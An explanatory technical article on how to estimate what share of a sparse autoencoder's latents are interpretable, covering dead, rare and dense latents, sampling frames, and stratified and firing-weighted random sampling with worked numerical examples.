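# Blind rating of randomly sampled sparse autoencoder latents: how to measure what share of a dictionary is interpretable

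## What it means to say that most latents are interpretable

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts are called latents (or features in many papers), and the full set, which can number from several hundred to tens of millions, is the autoencoder's dictionary. Developers who publish a dictionary often say that most of its latents are interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can work out what each of those latents responds to by reading the text on which it is active. This claim about a proportion matters most to people who have to rely on a dictionary they did not build, such as an outside auditor who studies a closed model through latents that the developer supplies.

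### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called the activation vector. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal case, in which each position in the list encodes exactly one concept and a researcher can find its meaning by looking at the inputs that activate it. Real networks are mostly not like this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single neuron in a very small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own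 combination of neurons, or direction. This works as long as few of the concepts occur at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. Its encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes one number for each latent $i$, the activation of that latent:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the latents that are still above zero. Each of the $F$ latents has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the activations, together with a fixed vector $\mathbf{b}$, the bias:

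$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}$$

Training pushes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ towards $\mathbf{x}$, while a penalty on the activations keeps most of them at zero. (Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few.)

Suppose, as a toy case, that a layer has four neurons and the dictionary has eight latents. On the word "bridge" in a travel article, the encoder's sums come out negative for five latents, so those five are off. Three are active: one for San Francisco landmarks at 10, one for transport infrastructure at 5 and one for travel writing at 5. With the bias at zero, the decoder computes

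$$10\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0,\,0) + 5\,(0,\,0.6,\,0.8,\,0) + 5\,(0,\,0,\,0.6,\,0.8) = (6,\,11,\,7,\,4).$$

If the real activation vector was (6.2, 10.9, 7.0, 3.7), the match is close, and the small difference is reconstruction error. The second neuron's value of 11 is the sum of 8 from the landmarks latent and 3 from the transport latent. Someone who looked only at that neuron would see the total, but the latents separate the two contributions.

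Real dictionaries are much larger. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides open dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

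The two equations and the training objective don't refer to meaning. We stipulated that one latent in the toy case was "for" landmarks, but someone has to find out what a real latent is for.

### Dashboards and explanations

People usually interpret a latent by looking at its dashboard, a page of text examples and statistics about it. The dashboard normally shows passages on which the latent is active, the next tokens it makes more or less likely, and its activation density, the share of tokens in some corpus on which it is active. Anthropic published the first widely copied version with its own dictionaries. The website Neuronpedia now hosts dashboards in the same style and lets users search more than 50 million latents and other vectors.

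One Neuronpedia dashboard shows a latent with a density of 0.006%, meaning that it is active on about six tokens in every 100,000. Its label is "documentation links and related topics". The latent promotes tokens including "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and suppresses tokens including "official" and "documentation". It may suppress "documentation", despite its label, because it is active just after such a word, where a menu or a heading comes next. Checking this would require reading the passages where the latent is active.

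The label is an explanation, a short description of what makes the latent active, usually written by a language model. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes a simple method: show GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 the passages with the strongest activations and ask what the latent is about. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a fuller pipeline, in which the model sees documents from across the range of activation strengths and writes a description of 10 to 20 tokens. Using only that description, it then predicts where the latent will be active in other text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. An explanation is in effect a hypothesis about the latent, so it can be wrong even if it is fluent.

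### Some latents, most latents, and the model's behaviour

Templeton and colleagues list "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" among their key results. The sentence has no quantifier, so it could mean that some latents are interpretable, that most are, or even that the interpretable ones account for how the model behaves. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ran into this ambiguity when they tested Anthropic's claims on an open model in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They point out that many latents could match human concepts while others match nothing, and that one would then need a way to tell which are which. They concluded that the method gives compelling demonstrations in selected cases but often falls short of the systematic reliability that safety-critical uses need.

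One good example is enough to show that some latents are interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues give several. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent is active, and when they switched that latent off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. This is strong evidence about that latent but not about the other 4,095. They also say that their examples are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze".

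The claim that most latents are interpretable is about the whole dictionary, so supporting it requires rating either every latent or a random sample. Finding some interpretable latents is not enough. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines a dictionary of 1,024 latents from a model of particle-detector events. Most matched none of the concepts that the researchers tested. With so many latents, some were bound to match a concept by chance, and only a few passed the checks for that. This result is not quite an interpretability rate, since a latent may track something that nobody tested. But a reader who saw only the few validated latents could not infer the results for the rest.

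Neither examples nor a random sample can show whether the interpretable latents account for the model's behaviour. A sample counts every latent equally, but the model's output may depend heavily on a few. The behaviour of interest may also depend on something the dictionary missed. As Ronge and colleagues note, researchers derive explanations from the text on which a latent is active, without considering how the latent affects what the model does.

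Developers sometimes try to fill the gap with a reconstruction figure. When Bricken and colleagues put the rebuilt activations back into their model, it kept 79% of the layer's reduction in loss. But that figure covers all the latents together, clear and unclear, and they describe how much of the model the latents explain as "the question we're least able to answer". In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions. In their more realistic setting, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those directions while explaining about 71% of the variance; the fourth recovered 43%. In their tests on real language models, dictionaries with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. So a dictionary can rebuild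 activations fairly well, or look readable, without having found the units the network itself uses.

### Why chosen examples cannot support a rate

If 1% of the latents in a dictionary of one million are clear, the developer can display 10,000 clear latents in a gallery. A visitor who spent one minute on each would need about 167 hours to view them all and would never see an unclear one. A developer whose dictionary is 99% clear could put up a gallery of the same size and quality, so such a gallery doesn't show what share of a dictionary is clear.

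A developer who is free to choose can display $k$ clear latents whenever the dictionary contains at least $k$ of them, so the visitor would see the same gallery in either case. The visitor can conclude only that at least $k/N$ of the dictionary's $N$ latents are clear, and this bound is usually tiny, even when $k$ is 10,000 rather than four. Random sampling can distinguish the two dictionaries. The chance that ten randomly drawn latents are all clear is about 90% in the dictionary where 99% are clear, and one in $10^{20}$ in the dictionary where 1% are.

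Templeton and colleagues open with four latents, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose these for their straightforward interpretations, and they say openly that the four are "not intended to be a representative example of all features". Their stated goal at that point is only to show that interpretable latents exist.

Scaling Monosemanticity also samples at random later in the paper. It reports a manual inspection of 50 latents and 50 neurons and automated scores for 100 of each, and finds the latents significantly more interpretable on average. This is the right kind of evidence, but for a different question, because latents could easily be more interpretable than neurons and still be unclear more often than not. It is a mistake to cite the Golden Gate Bridge latent as a reason to believe that most of the 34 million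 latents are like it.

Selection can also happen before a random draw. If a developer filters the dictionary for latents that look interpretable and then samples at random from what is left, the result applies to the filtered pool, not to the whole dictionary.

### The interpretability rate and its four parts

The interpretability rate is the share of latents that meet a stated test of interpretability. As a formula, with $L$ for the list of latents, $C$ for the text, $T$ for the test and $J$ for the judge:

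$$R(L, C, T, J) = \frac{\text{number of latents in } L \text{ that pass } T \text{ on } C \text{ according to } J}{\text{number of latents in } L}$$

A percentage reported without all four is hard to interpret and impossible to check, because each can change the result substantially.

The share of latents that are interpretable depends on the sampling frame, which is the list $L$. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, roughly 65% of latents were never active on a test sample of ten million tokens, so "most latents are interpretable" can only be true if the frame excludes them. The share also depends on how often the sampled latents are active. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of molecular structure, samples latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, after an earlier design had landed in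 a high-frequency band where almost no latent was crisply interpretable. Both bands belong to the same kind of dictionary, but the rate in one is a poor guide to the rate in the other.

The share of latents rated interpretable depends on which text raters see, including both the corpus and the part of the activation range from which the passages come. For the Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script accounts for 98% of tokens at high activation but only 25% where the latent is barely active. Similarly, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates by eye from the published graph that less than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's activations fit its name. The usual reply, that strong activations affect the model's output most, is reasonable, but a rate based on strong activations alone should be reported with that restriction.

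Whether a latent counts as interpretable depends on the test. The Boltz-1 study uses intruder detection, in which the judge sees five passages and must find the one that does not activate the latent. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If a latent passes whenever the judge does significantly better than chance, 61 of 141 latents (43%) count as interpretable. The paper itself uses a stricter threshold of 50% accuracy. Other tests, such as detection and fuzzing, measure how well an explanation predicts activations, but they can miss latents that don't respond to new text matching the explanation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight latents with automated interpretability scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero, meaning that none of the new text written to fit the explanation activated them. For three of the eight, the problem may be how the new passages began.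 The same study also found latents with poor automated scores that looked interpretable on inspection.

The share of latents that count as interpretable can depend on whether the judge is a person or a language model. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found a high rank correlation of 0.85 between human and model scores, but the human mostly found the latents more interpretable than the models did. Two judges can rank latents in nearly the same order and still put very different numbers of them above a pass mark.

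A complete claim might therefore be, "Based on blind ratings by two people using a published rubric, we estimate that 60% of the latents active on at least one in a million tokens of a named web corpus have a single clear meaning across their activation range."

To test whether most latents are interpretable, the tester first counts the latents that are never, rarely or almost always active, and fixes the sampling frame. The tester then draws a random sample that neither they nor the developer could have influenced. Raters score the dashboards without knowing which show real latents and which are controls, and a judge model adds detection and fuzzing scores for the same sample. The tester checks these automated scores against the human ratings and against a null baseline, which is a comparison dictionary with a deliberately randomized component, then reports the share of latents rated interpretable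 with its margin of error.

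## Counting dead, rare and dense latents before sampling

Before drawing a sample, the tester measures how often each latent fires. Some latents never fire on the tester's text, so a rater would have nothing to read. Others fire on so many tokens that a rater would learn little about them from a handful of passages. Keeping or dropping these latents can change the interpretability rate by tens of percentage points.

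### Activation density and its histogram

To measure activation density, the tester runs the model over a corpus, feeds the activation vector at each token to the encoder, and counts the tokens on which each latent is active. For a corpus of $N$ tokens, the measured density of latent $i$ is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > 0\right]$$

where the term after the sum equals 1 if the latent is active on token $t$ and 0 if it is not. The Neuronpedia latent labelled "documentation links and related topics", with its density of 0.006%, would fire about 600 times in ten million tokens.

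The count should leave out padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, as McDougall and colleagues do. Otherwise, a latent that fires only on the start marker of each 1,024-token sequence would have a density of about 0.1% without ever responding to a word. The densities of all the latents should add up to the average number active per token, which developers often publish. A large mismatch suggests that the tester has loaded the dictionary wrongly or is using text very different from the developers'.

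Bricken and colleagues give a typical density range of one in a thousand to one in a million, so a histogram with a linear axis would put almost every latent in the first bar. They therefore plot the logarithm of the density, which is about −4.2 for the documentation latent. Zero has no logarithm, so latents that never fired need their own bar or a count beside the plot.

The histogram is worth drawing because it often has more than one hump. In one of the 2023 dictionaries, one hump is near $10^{-7}$ and another is near $10^{-5}$. Bricken and colleagues say that, anecdotally, almost all the latents in the higher-density hump are interpretable and almost none in the lower-density one are. They call the lower-density hump the ultralow density cluster and think it is an artefact of training. In dictionaries with many latents and a strong sparsity penalty, the humps often overlap, so they need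 further statistics, such as the latent's bias, to separate the clusters.

The position of the lower hump also varies between dictionaries. In an outside replication published alongside the original study, Neel Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents in his dictionary formed an ultra-low cluster with densities below $10^{-4}$. The 2023 study set its cut-off at $10^{-6}$, a hundred times lower. The documentation latent would count as ultra-rare under Nanda's cut-off. Each dictionary's cut-off therefore has to come from its own histogram.

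### Why "dead" depends on the test corpus

A dead latent is one that never fires in a test corpus, which is weaker than never firing at all. Suppose that a latent has a true density of $p$ and that each token activates it independently with that probability. The chance that $N$ tokens all miss it is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

A latent that fires on one token in ten million therefore looks dead in $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of tests on ten million tokens. If a dictionary contained a million such latents, about 370,000 of them would look dead in a test of that size, and about 45 would in a test on 100 million tokens. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 5%, a latent that never fires in $N$ tokens probably has a density below $3/N$, which for ten million tokens is three in ten million.

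Real firings aren't independent. A latent for chess openings may fire thirty times in an article about chess and then not at all for thousands of documents. If a latent fires on average $m$ times in each document where it fires at all, what matters is the chance of missing every such document, and the formula becomes

$$e^{-Np/m}$$

With $m = 10$, the latent that looked dead in 37% of tests looks dead in 90% of them ($e^{-0.1}$), although its density and the corpus size are unchanged.

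A corpus made of many short extracts reduces this problem. For their dashboards, Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens but took only ten from each context, so the tokens came from ten million contexts. McDougall and colleagues measured densities on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which is about half as many tokens but only one two-hundredth as many contexts. If a latent's subject appears in one context in 100,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 50,000 sequences would contain it, whereas ten million contexts would contain it about a hundred times. The smaller sample was adequate for McDougall and colleagues' study of frequent latents, but it is a poor basis for declaring a latent dead.

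Latents can also fire together. In Nanda's replication, 95% of the ultra-rare latents fired together on a single input. Whether a test corpus contains such an input could change how a large part of the dictionary is classified. It is therefore sensible to repeat the count on a separate corpus, and to run the apparently dead latents on a larger one before discarding them.

Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the language and subject of the corpus. A latent for Korean grammar may never activate on English web pages. An outside auditor often doesn't know what text the developer used, so a list of dead latents that comes with the dictionary may not apply to the text the auditor cares about.

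*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that latents it had classed as dead still fired occasionally, though far less than once per test window. It suggests that training had settled into a poor solution. Bricken and colleagues found that longer training kills off more of the ultralow cluster, and they warn that a count of dead latents misses some that are dead in practice. A dictionary with a dead count of zero can therefore still contain many useless latents.

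### How training methods have changed the counts

Latents die because the reconstruction error adjusts a latent's weights only on tokens where it is active. If an update leaves the latent inactive on every token, the error produces no gradient to reactivate it.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them. At four points in training, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors at their batch size. They then reset each one to point toward an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

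Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two other measures, which they used for a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. They start each latent with its encoder weights equal to its decoder direction, and they add an auxiliary loss. The auxiliary loss takes the error left over by the active latents, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and asks a set of dead latents to produce an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of it:

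$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert \mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert_2^2$$

The dead latents receive a training signal again, and some become useful enough to activate normally. In tests without such measures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die.

Variants of the auxiliary loss are common in work from 2026. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) applies it to at most 256 dead latents at a time and caps its weight in the total loss at 1/32. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, trained dictionaries on the output of a Gemini text-embedding model, both with and without the auxiliary loss. The table gives the resulting counts beside the older ones.

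| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Test for "dead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | 4,096 | 168 (4%) | Silent on 100 million tokens |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 2% | Silent on 10 million tokens |
| Same study | 4,194,304 | about 35% | Same |
| Same study | 33,554,432 | about 65% | Same |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | Silent on 10 million tokens |
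| *Explanations that Transfer*, no auxiliary loss | 9,216 | 2,713 (29%) | Silent on the training corpus and training queries |
| Same study, with auxiliary loss | 9,216 | 38 (0.4%) | Same |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 16,384 | at most 3 | Silent on the last 10 million activations at a training checkpoint |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the models and test corpora differ. Comparisons within a single study are stronger evidence that the training method explains a difference. The two figures from *Explanations that Transfer* are averages over three runs with 64 latents active at a time. With 256 active latents and no auxiliary loss, only 4% were dead, so the sparsity setting also matters.

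*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found almost no dead latents in dictionaries of 65,536 latents trained with the auxiliary loss. In smaller dictionaries trained without it, 61–83% were dead on the open model Qwen3-8B and 54–69% on Gemma 2 2B, depending on the layer. This variation is a reason to count dead latents separately for each dictionary in a released set such as *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers the layers of several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

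Some newer methods try to stop latents from dying. *Size Doesn't Matter* uses an encoder that scores latents by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation vector. This cut the dead share on Gemma 2 2B to 0.1% or less without an auxiliary loss, but left between 28% and 72% of latents dead on Qwen3-8B. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the weights during training and reports that the dead share in standard autoencoders with about 4,000 latents fell from roughly 20% to nearly zero.

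These successes don't carry over to every kind of model. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95% across language, vision, protein and genomic models. Every language model it tried had some training setup that left no dead latents, but for many of the protein and vision models, even the best setup left most latents dead. In the worst cases, at least 75% stayed dead even with the auxiliary loss. These were models in which a few positions of the activation vector are consistently large on every token.

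For a language model in 2026, a large share of dead latents points to a training choice that the developer could have made differently. A small share is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the auxiliary loss rewards revived latents for reducing error, whether or not a person can interpret them. Reviving latents also complicates comparisons between older and newer dictionaries. The least useful latents in an older dictionary may have died, which removes them from the sampling frame, while a newer dictionary keeps similar latents barely alive and in the frame. The newer dictionary could then have a lower interpretability rate even if it contains more interpretable latents.

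### What exclusions do to the interpretability rate

If the excluded latents count as not interpretable, the rate for the whole dictionary is the rate in the sampling frame multiplied by the share of latents in the frame:

$$R_{\text{all}} = R_{\text{frame}} \times \frac{\text{latents in the frame}}{\text{latents in the dictionary}}$$

Besides the 168 dead latents, Bricken and colleagues identified 292 ultralow-density latents, which fired on fewer than one in a million tokens and were atypical in other ways. They excluded both groups before any rating, which left 3,636 of the 4,096. If 90% of those were interpretable (an illustrative figure, not their result), that would be about 3,272 latents. The same judgements would then give a share of 83% if only the dead latents were excluded, or 80% if the whole dictionary were counted.

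The gap is much wider for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, where about 65% of latents were dead. If 80% of its live latents were interpretable, they would make up only 28% of the whole dictionary. At the same 80% rate, interpretable latents would make up 78% of the dictionary with 1 million latents and 52% of the one with 4 million. But the number of interpretable latents would rise with dictionary size, from about 0.8 million to 2.2 million and then 9.4 million. A researcher who wants as many interpretable latents as possible would choose the largest dictionary, even though it has the lowest overall rate.

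Live latents are the better denominator for most purposes, because a latent that never fires can't mislead anyone reading the active ones. But a claim about "34 million interpretable latents" requires the full count, including dead latents.

Leaving out rare latents is harder to justify, because they do fire. Researchers often drop them for being hard to interpret, but rarity alone is an unreliable sign of that. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between a latent's density and how well a judge could detect it from its explanation. One of the clearest latents, for a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the breathing muscle), was active on just 159 of 500,000 samples. McDougall and colleagues found that less frequent latents in Gemma Scope 2 score slightly better on an automated test. Both results are compatible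 with what the 2023 study found in its ultralow cluster, which was a specific group of odd latents, but they suggest that a tester should look at some of a dictionary's rare latents before excluding them all. An auditor searching for rare behaviour has a further reason to keep them.

A latent can also fire too rarely to be rated. A dashboard with 20 different passages needs at least 20 firings, preferably in separate documents. On ten million tokens, that is a density of two in a million. The tester should list a latent below this density as unrated instead of counting it as a failure or calling it dead. A larger corpus will often supply the missing passages.

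Density estimates near such a cut-off are noisy. If firings are independent, the relative error is about one over the square root of their number, so it is about 32% for ten firings and 10% for a hundred. If firings cluster, the errors are larger. Latents close to the cut-off will therefore fall above it in one corpus and below it in another, so the tester has to settle the list using one stated corpus before rating begins.

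### Dense latents: artefacts or real signals?

Latents that fire very often are at the other end of the histogram. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and also report results at 5%, 20% and 30%. The threshold affects how the share of dense latents varies across layers, as well as the total. In the first few layers of Gemma 2 2B, the share jumps at some layers under the 5% and 10% thresholds but not under 20% and 30%.

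Dense latents are few but account for a good deal of activity. Figures from Sun and colleagues for layer 25 of that model imply that about 105 of roughly 16,000 latents, or 0.6%, are dense. Each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so an average token activates at least ten of them. A random sample of 100 latents would contain no dense ones about half the time, so a tester who wants to study them has to sample them separately.

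Researchers disagree about whether dense latents should exist. Their dashboards are often hard to interpret, which led some to suspect that the latents are a by-product of training. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith proposed a penalty to remove them. Gemma Scope 2 uses an aggressive penalty of this kind, and McDougall and colleagues report that it eliminates every latent with a density above 10%. Sun and colleagues argue that such efforts are misguided, because dense latents reflect signals that are present on a large share of tokens. Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote the proposal, the paper that criticises it and Gemma Scope 2, so the two positions don't belong to separate groups of researchers.

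For their main evidence, Sun and colleagues trained an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the directions that its dense latents span. They deleted those directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which had far fewer dense latents. If the training procedure alone produced dense latents, their number should have stayed about the same. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again after retraining. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

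They also found that dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions along a line needs two latents. To measure this, they compare latent $i$ with every other latent $j$, multiply the cosine similarity of the two encoder vectors by that of the two decoder vectors, and keep the largest product:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i, \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_j\right)\cdot\cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j\right)$$

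Two exactly opposite latents have similarities of −1 and −1, so the product is 1. Near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked and found none. Most latents with a density above 30% scored over 0.9. A single signal may therefore count as two latents in an interpretability rate.

Some dense latents have identifiable roles. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text, and others affect how spread out the model's predictions are. Twenty-one dense latents at layer 25 mainly promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. A rater who saw only the passages on which such a latent fires might find no pattern, but would spot the letter at once if also shown the affected tokens.

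Some dense latents in the middle layers are harder to judge because they seem to follow whatever the current text is about. In one document, a pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer; in another, the same pair switched between healthcare and press conferences. Sun and colleagues steered the model along these latents' directions and asked a judge model which latent's example passages the new text resembled more. With examples from the same document, the verdict was undecided in about 2–5% of cases for the pairs that responded best, compared with 53–80% with examples from other documents. A latent like this may have a real function in the model and still fail an ordinary test of interpretability, because a dashboard takes its passages from many documents. Sun and colleagues accept that it could instead represent some general property that people find hard to name.

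The retraining experiment is good evidence that something in the activations gives rise to dense latents, at least in the layer Sun and colleagues studied, but it doesn't show that people can interpret them. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer signals. Most of their interpretive work also concerns one model. Even if a penalty removes every dense latent from a dictionary, the underlying signals may remain. If they are real, the penalty presumably spreads them over less frequent latents or leaves them in the reconstruction error. A tester comparing penalised and unpenalised dictionaries should therefore look at reconstruction error as well as interpretability rates.

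### The counts to report

With the following figures, a reader can recompute the rate under a different choice of frame:

- The total number of latents in the dictionary, including any that the developer removed before release.
- The name of the test corpus, with its number of tokens and documents, the number of tokens taken from each document, and the special tokens left out.
- The number of latents that never fired, with the density that this silence rules out (about $3/N$ if firings are independent).
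- The number that fired but fell below the cut-off for rare latents, with the cut-off and the reason for it. Latents with too few passages for a dashboard need their own line.
- The number of dense latents at a density of 10%, and at any other threshold the tester used.
- The number of latents left in the sampling frame, and the interpretability rate as a share of the frame, of all live latents and of the whole dictionary. For the last two, the tester has to say whether unrated latents count as failures or as unknown.
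- The histogram itself on a log scale, with the cut-offs marked, and a file that lists the density of every latent.

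## Drawing a random sample that nobody could have chosen

After the density counts, the tester has a sampling frame. At two minutes each, a frame of 16,384 latents would take one person about 546 hours to rate, so testers rate a sample and infer the rest. This inference is sound only if chance alone decides which latents they rate. A developer has an interest in the outcome, but testers can also bias it accidentally, for example by skipping a page that looks broken.

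### The simple draw

In a simple random sample, every latent in the frame has the same chance of selection. The tester follows four rules:

1. Fix the frame and save it to a file before anyone rates a latent.
2. Draw $n$ different latents from the $N$ in the frame, so that every set of $n$ is equally likely. Statisticians call this sampling without replacement.
3. Keep every latent drawn, and never swap one for another.
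4. Count a latent that nobody can rate as a failure, or report such latents on a separate line.

Let $y_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ passes the test and 0 if it doesn't, and let $S$ be the sample. The estimated interpretability rate is the share of the sample that passes:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} y_i$$

Each latent has a chance of $n/N$ of being in $S$, so the estimates from all possible samples average out to the true rate. The error in any single estimate depends mainly on $n$. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) took a plain random sample of 64 latents from each dictionary they had trained on the Pythia family of open language models, and a judge model scored them.

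The first rule prevents the tester from adjusting the frame based on the results. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* discloses something similar. The researchers chose their band of densities because another measure suggested that the effect they were looking for, a link between interpretability and recurrence across training runs, was concentrated there. In the appendix, they tell readers to interpret the stability results with this choice in mind. Without that warning, readers would have assumed the band was part of the original plan.

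Breaking the third rule hides the uncertainty about latents that can't be rated. Suppose 20% of the latents in a frame have too few passages to rate, and raters would pass 80% of the others. A tester who keeps drawing until there are 100 ratable latents will report a rate of about 80%. A tester who keeps the original 100 will find about 64 that pass, 16 that fail and 20 with no verdict. The second tester can report that the rate for the frame is somewhere between 64% and 84%, while the first reports only a single figure from that range.

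In general, if a share $u$ of the frame is unratable and a share $r$ of the rest passes, the rate satisfies

$$(1-u)\,r \;\le\; R \;\le\; (1-u)\,r + u$$

Counting unratable latents as failures gives the lower end. Reporting them separately lets a reader work out both ends.

### Stratifying by activation density

A simple draw picks up groups of latents roughly in proportion to their size, so it may miss a small group entirely. To avoid this, the tester can divide the frame into strata by activation density, draw a separate random sample from each stratum, and combine the results. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ latents, and a share $\hat{r}_h$ of those sampled from it pass, the estimate for the whole frame is

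$$\hat{R}_{\text{strat}} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{r}_h$$

Consider an invented frame of 20,000 latents with three strata:

| Stratum | Latents | Share of latents | Share of firings | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 12,000 | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| Middling | 7,980 | 39.9% | 55% | 90% |
| Dense | 20 | 0.1% | 40% | 10% |

Suppose that a tester rates 50 rare latents, 50 middling ones and all 20 dense ones, and that the results happen to match the true rates exactly. Then 25, 45 and 2 latents pass, or 72 out of 120. Reporting this as 60% would be a mistake, because dense latents make up a sixth of the sample but only a thousandth of the frame. Weighting each stratum by its size gives

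$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.399 \times 0.9 + 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.659$$

or about 66%.

The weights drop out if the tester samples every stratum at the same rate. The Boltz-1 study split its band of densities into three bins with equal numbers of latents and drew 50 from each, so a plain average describes the band. (Nine of the 150 then failed a screen for latents that fire too widely or in too few proteins. Seventeen of the remaining 141 passed the study's stricter threshold, which is 12.1%, or 11.3% if the nine count as failures.)

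The boundaries between strata need to be in the frame file before rating starts. A tester who sets them afterwards can group the latents in whatever way gives a stratum the most pleasing rate.

### Weighting by firings

The figure of 66% is the chance that a latent picked from the list is interpretable. Someone who reads the latents active on a transcript needs a different figure, namely the chance that a latent they see firing is interpretable. For that, each latent has to count in proportion to its density $\hat{p}_i$:

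$$R_{\text{fire}} = \frac{\sum_i \hat{p}_i\, y_i}{\sum_i \hat{p}_i}$$

If density and interpretability are unrelated within each stratum, the invented dictionary gives

$$0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.55 \times 0.9 + 0.40 \times 0.1 = 0.56$$

The firing-weighted rate is ten points lower, mostly because 20 latents, only two of them interpretable, produce 40% of the firings. A developer could truthfully quote either rate, so "66% interpretable" needs the words "of latents" after it.

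To estimate the firing-weighted rate directly, the tester draws latents with probability proportional to their density, allowing repeats, and takes the share of draws that pass. A stratified sample also works if the tester weights the sampled latents within each stratum by density, and each stratum by its share of all firings.

Reweighting a uniform sample is a poor substitute. About nine in ten uniform samples of 100 from this frame would contain no dense latents. Reweighting one of those samples would give a firing-weighted rate of around 87%, because rare and middling latents would account for all the firings in it.

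### Why dense latents need rating in full

The same problem arises at realistic sizes. If 20 latents in a frame of 16,384 are dense, the chance that a uniform sample of 100 includes at least one is

$$1 - \binom{16364}{100} \Big/ \binom{16384}{100} \approx 0.115$$

or about 11.5%. For a 95% chance of including even one, the sample would need about 2,300 latents. Rating all 20 takes 40 minutes at two minutes each, and it removes sampling error from that stratum altogether.

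Rating one or two dense latents wouldn't be enough, because they differ so much. Sun and colleagues used automated tests to sort theirs into six kinds, and a rater who drew a first-letter latent would learn almost nothing about the latents that track position in the text.

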